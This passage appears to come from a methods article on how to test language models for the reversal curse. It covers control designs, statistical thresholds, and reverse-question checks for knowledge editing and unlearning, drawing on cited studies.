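The model also needs equal practice with every name as a cue and as an answer. Otherwise, it may fail because it has never had to produce a name, or pass because it produces that name after almost anything. When Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities of correct and random names, the correct name had always come first in training, but some of the random names may have come last, which would have given the model practice in producing them. This might explain why the random name was more probable in 11 of the 12 runs. Across all 12, it was on average about 1.7 times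 as probable as the correct name.

An experimenter can cancel out such preferences by testing two facts against each other. Let A be the name that belongs with description B, and A′ the name that belongs with B′. The strength of the reverse link is then

L = [log P(A|B) − log P(A′|B)] − [log P(A|B′) − log P(A′|B′)]

If the model simply favours A′, both brackets fall by the same amount and L stays at zero. L becomes positive only if the model connects particular names with particular descriptions. Pigeon researchers use the same logic when they compare pecking on reversals of rewarded pairs with pecking on reversals of unrewarded pairs.

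Prompts should not hint that pairs work both ways. A prompt that calls two names "partners", or that includes worked examples of other facts being reversed, could encourage symmetry, just as biased instructions can in people. Navarro and Wasserman's consent form described only what people would see and press, and their instructions never mentioned two-way pairs.

Testers can also mistake a failure caused by unfamiliar wording for one caused by word order. The diffusion model LLaDA lost most of its accuracy on a forward question when He and colleagues rephrased it. A test therefore needs reworded forward questions as well as reverse questions. Wording seems to matter less for facts that probably appeared in many forms in a model's training data. Calderon and colleagues compared literal and natural phrasings of their Wikipedia questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect.

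### Does "A is B" imply "B is A"?

Some critics object that the reversal curse is not a failure of logic, because some sentences of the form "A is B", such as "The apple is red", do not reverse. Even when a sentence can be reversed, people may not infer this from the word "is". When they read that Daphne Barrington is the director of a film, they can tell what kind of statement it is because they know that a film usually has one director and that "Daphne Barrington" sounds like a person. On this view, a model that cannot reverse the sentence may lack detailed knowledge about films and directors. The critics add that if the reversed sentence never appears in the training data, that is some evidence that people don't write it.

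Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse a basic failure of logical deduction, although they add that this simplifies the picture. Their argument treats "is" as an equals sign, which suits their own sentences, but the objection is right that "is" does not always work this way in English. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) therefore defines the curse by the inverse relation, as Jeon and colleagues do. A model has the curse if it handles statements of the form aRb but has difficulty with bR⁻¹a.

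The other two points are weaker. GPT-3 reversed the same invented facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, so its training had covered directors and films well enough for the task. The rarity of a reversed sentence affects how often a text begins "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is", but not which name should come next. The training data paired that film with only one name, so there was no better candidate.

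A good test should still include relations that do not reverse. If all the test facts are marriages, a model can get a perfect score by treating every relation as symmetric, an error called over-reversal.

| Fact in training | Question | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is married to Ben | Who is Ben married to? | Answers "Ann" |
| Ann is Ben's mother | Who is Ben's mother? | Answers "Ann" |
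| Ann is Ben's mother | Who is Ann's mother? | Finds "Ben" no more likely than other names |
| Ann lives in Torrith | Who lives in Torrith? | Finds "Ann" more likely, but allows for others |

The last row is hard to mark as right or wrong. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) had this problem in *GONE*, a benchmark for removing facts from models, because everyday relations such as "used for" have many valid answers. They report strict scores on inverse questions only for relations such as "capital of", which usually have a single answer in each direction.

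### A ring of six names

In Navarro and Wasserman's conflict trials, people who inferred the reverse of a pair were drawn to a wrong answer. An experimenter could rewrite this design as finetuning data, though nobody seems to have done so.

A test could use three invented people (Dorvan, Ilmek and Saffa) and three invented towns (Quenby, Torrith and Welmar). The training data describes a password game in which each signal has one reply, with statements such as "The reply to Dorvan is Quenby" and "The reply to Quenby is Ilmek". The pairs form a ring, which closes when the reply to Welmar is Dorvan, so each name is a signal once and a reply once. People and towns alternate, so every signal has three candidate replies of the right kind (towns for a person, people for a town).

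| Signal | Trained reply | Reverse reply | Neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorvan | Quenby | Welmar | Torrith |
| Quenby | Ilmek | Dorvan | Saffa |
| Ilmek | Torrith | Quenby | Welmar |
| Torrith | Saffa | Ilmek | Dorvan |
| Saffa | Welmar | Torrith | Quenby |
| Welmar | Dorvan | Saffa | Ilmek |

*A conflict test for a language model, adapted from the design of Navarro and Wasserman.*

If a model reads "The reply to Dorvan is Quenby" and infers the reverse, it will be more likely to answer Dorvan than Saffa when the signal is Quenby, although the correct reply is Ilmek. Saffa is the neutral comparison because it is three links from Quenby in both directions, so neither reversing one link nor chaining two leads to it. Every name serves once as the trained reply, once as the reverse reply and once as the neutral reply.

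Suppose partway through training, the model gives trained replies a score of 2 and neutral replies a score of 0. Reverse replies also score 0 if the model does not infer reverses, but score 1 if it has a reverse link half as strong as the forward one. If two names have scores s and t, the first gets eˢ / (eˢ + eᵗ) of their combined probability.

| | Trained against neutral (no conflict) | Trained against reverse (conflict) | Reverse against neutral |
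|---|---|---|---|
| Model that does not infer reverses | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Model with a half-strength reverse link | 88% | 73% | 73% |

*Predicted share of the probability that goes to the first name in each comparison.*

Ordinary next-token prediction should produce the upper row. In the four-word model, each training step on "The reply to Quenby is Ilmek" lowers the scores of Dorvan and Saffa equally if they start out equal.

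The experimenter should test the model several times during training, because training will gradually remove any reverse link. Dorvan is a wrong reply to Quenby, so the model learns to avoid it. A model whose links were perfectly symmetric could never learn the whole ring. To answer Quenby correctly, it would need a stronger link between Quenby and Ilmek than between Dorvan and Quenby. Each link round the ring would likewise have to be stronger than the one before, so the first link would have to be stronger than itself, which is impossible.

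The prompt would contain only the signal, with no options, so the model would have to produce Dorvan from Quenby and could not use the forward link to recognize the pair, as people could in Navarro and Wasserman's task. Rejecting options, as Carrillo and colleagues suspect their networks did, would not help the model either, because training gives it equal reason to reject the reverse and neutral replies. The names should be short, preferably one token each, since transformers have more trouble reversing facts about longer names.

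The ring measures a model's tendency to reverse, whether or not reversing is sensible. The experimenter should therefore also teach the model a set of invented marriages in one direction and test it in the other. Ideally, the model would reverse the marriages but not the passwords.

### How many right answers are enough?

Four such rings would provide 24 signals. For each one, the experimenter checks whether the model finds the reverse reply more probable than the neutral one. A model with no reverse link should do so about half the time, and the chance of its doing so 17 or more times is

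P(X ≥ 17) = [C(24, 17) + C(24, 18) + … + C(24, 24)] / 2²⁴ = 0.032

C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k signals out of 24. Sixteen would not meet the usual 5% standard, because the chance of 16 or more is 0.076.

A score of 17 also rules out a simple preference for certain names. To choose the reverse reply every time among the three people, a model would have to prefer Dorvan to Saffa, Saffa to Ilmek, and Ilmek to Dorvan. No fixed order of preference includes all three, so a model that ignores the signal can get at most two of every three right, or 16 out of 24.

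Each of the 24 probes must test a different fact. Suppose the probes were instead six versions of a question about each of four pairs, and the model answered all six versions the same way. A guessing model would then have a 31% chance of getting at least three pairs right and scoring 18 or more. Berglund and colleagues avoided this mistake when they compared probabilities. They tried ten prompts for each of 30 facts but averaged the results for each fact, so the sample size in their statistical tests was 30 rather than 300.

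An experimenter should report both exact answers and probabilities. Exact answers show whether the model can use a reverse link in practice, but they would miss a link as weak as the baboons'. A difference in probability can reveal such a link, but it does not mean the model would ever give the right answer.

Psychologists report results for each animal, and model researchers should do the same for each training run. If three of 12 runs reverse all 24 pairs and the other nine get 12 right by guessing, the average is 15 out of 24, which looks like a weak reverse link in every run. Berglund and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 three times, and the average log-probability of the correct name was −10.5, −19.5 and −10.9. The names were thousands of times less probable in the second run than in the others, although none of the three showed a reverse link.

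More runs also give more chances to pass by luck. If the answers in 12 runs are all random guesses, the chance that at least one run scores 17 or more out of 24 is 32%. Requiring 19 lowers this to 4%.

### Facts in the prompt

A fact in the prompt is a little like the sample that stays on the screen in many of the human studies that Chartier and Fagot criticized. Both let the subject look back from B to A without remembering the link. The analogy, which Chartier and Fagot do not draw, is imperfect because people who see two pictures together may remember them as a pair and reverse it later, whereas a fact in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged.

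Researchers should report scores for facts given in the prompt separately from scores for facts stored in the weights. The prompt version is still useful as a control. If a model cannot answer a reverse question even with the fact in the prompt, it may not understand the question, so its failure without the fact is weak evidence of what it has stored. Researchers should also report scores with and without thinking separately, because a model that writes before answering can put the fact into its own context.

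### What does one answer show about knowledge?

Many tests of factual knowledge ask about each fact in one direction only. A wrong answer does not show that the fact is absent, since the model might answer correctly if asked the other way round. Calderon and colleagues therefore separate storing a fact from knowing it. They ask each question eight times and calculate

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

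A model counts as having stored a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of two tasks that give it the original article up to the missing words. It counts as knowing the fact only if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions, two in each direction. By this measure, more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were on facts it had stored.

The strict definition counts a fact that the model can recall in only one direction as unknown, just like a fact that it cannot recall at all. Reporting a separate average for each direction doesn't solve this, because the averages don't show how many facts the model can recall in both. GPT-5 scored 82.9% and 74% in the two directions on the facts it had stored, so it could have answered both questions for anywhere from 57% to 74% of them. It would be more informative to report how many facts a model can recall in both directions, only forward, only in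 reverse, and in neither.

A correct answer can also mislead, because the model may give it only when the question is asked in one direction. This matters in practice to researchers who edit models to replace outdated facts and to those who try to make models forget private or dangerous ones.

### Edited facts

The one-way edits that Guo and colleagues made to diffusion models would have passed a test without reverse questions. In the Dream model, the edits carried over to 88.4% of paraphrases but did not improve the reverse score.

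Autoregressive models behave similarly. Guo and colleagues report that published editing methods raised reverse scores by less than three percentage points in GPT-J and Llama 2. Finetuning the diffusion models on the new fact, with limits on how much the weights could change, slightly lowered their reverse scores.

Reverse scores should be compared with a baseline measured before the edit. Before editing, LLaDA and Dream gave the desired answer to about a fifth of the reverse questions, so a similar score afterwards is not evidence that the edit worked.

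Adding the reverse direction does not guarantee that a model can use the new fact freely. Guo and colleagues also tested the models on 2,272 questions that the models had answered wrongly before editing. After the most successful edits, LLaDA gave at least a partly correct answer to 32.5% of them and Dream to 44.6%. The scores were lower when the questions were reworded.

Editing a fact might also change its reverse if the model represented relations differently. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial networks of facts. Some developed an internal structure that ties a relation to its inverse. Changing a fact also changed its reverse in these models, but not in models without that structure. Large models trained on ordinary text may not develop the same structure.

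### Forgotten facts

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama 3.2 model forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, a process called unlearning. For example, they asked directly how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and in reverse which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. They wrote 15 versions of each question and counted a fact as forgotten only if none of them revealed it.

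| Method | Direct, after direct training | Reverse, after direct training | Direct, after fuller training | Reverse, after fuller training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 12% | 24% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of the 25 facts that the model still revealed in the experiments of Peleg and colleagues. Before unlearning, it revealed 92% of them in answer to direct questions and 100% in answer to reverse ones. The fuller training included reverse questions.*

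After training on direct questions alone, three of the five methods seemed to have removed most of the facts, but the models could still recall nearly all of them when asked in reverse. The fuller training, which added reverse questions, fixed this for NPO and mostly for PDU, but did not help RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads about the topic. The fuller training also included a wider range of facts for the model to keep, so the reverse questions may not account for all of the improvement.

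The reverse scores probably overstate how much survived. Each reverse question gives a detail and asks which topic it belongs to, so the answer is always the same disaster. A model that had forgotten the 73 seconds could still answer "Challenger", because few space shuttles have broken apart. A stricter test would use facts whose answers differ from one another in both directions.

The low reverse scores of GradDiff and JensUn++ also need checking before they are taken as evidence that forgetting carried over from one direction to the other. These models had also stopped answering other questions about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, and their accuracy on such questions fell from 44% to zero. They had apparently learned to avoid the whole subject. An unlearning test therefore needs questions about neighbouring facts, for much the same reason that a reversal test needs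 relations that do not reverse. With the fuller training, JensUn++ revealed none of the 25 facts, while its accuracy on everything it was supposed to keep fell only from 51.1% to 50.5%.

The GONE benchmark avoids the problem of a single shared answer by using Wikidata facts about many different people, places and films. Dahal and colleagues trained models to forget these facts using only direct questions. They scored forgetting from 0, when the model's reply contained all of the original answer, to 1, when it contained none. Training with NPO raised a Llama 3 model's score from 0.07 to 0.64 on direct questions, but only from 0.10 to 0.21 on inverse questions.

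The gap was even larger for a Mistral model after gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the original answers less probable. The model's forgetting score rose from 0.25 to 0.99 on direct questions but fell from 0.36 to 0.32 on inverse ones. With NPO, the same model scored 0.99 on direct questions and 0.73 on inverse ones, so how far forgetting carries over to inverse questions depends on both the method and the model. The scoring also counts gibberish as forgetting, so a damaged model can score well, but this does not explain why gradient ascent left the inverse answers intact.
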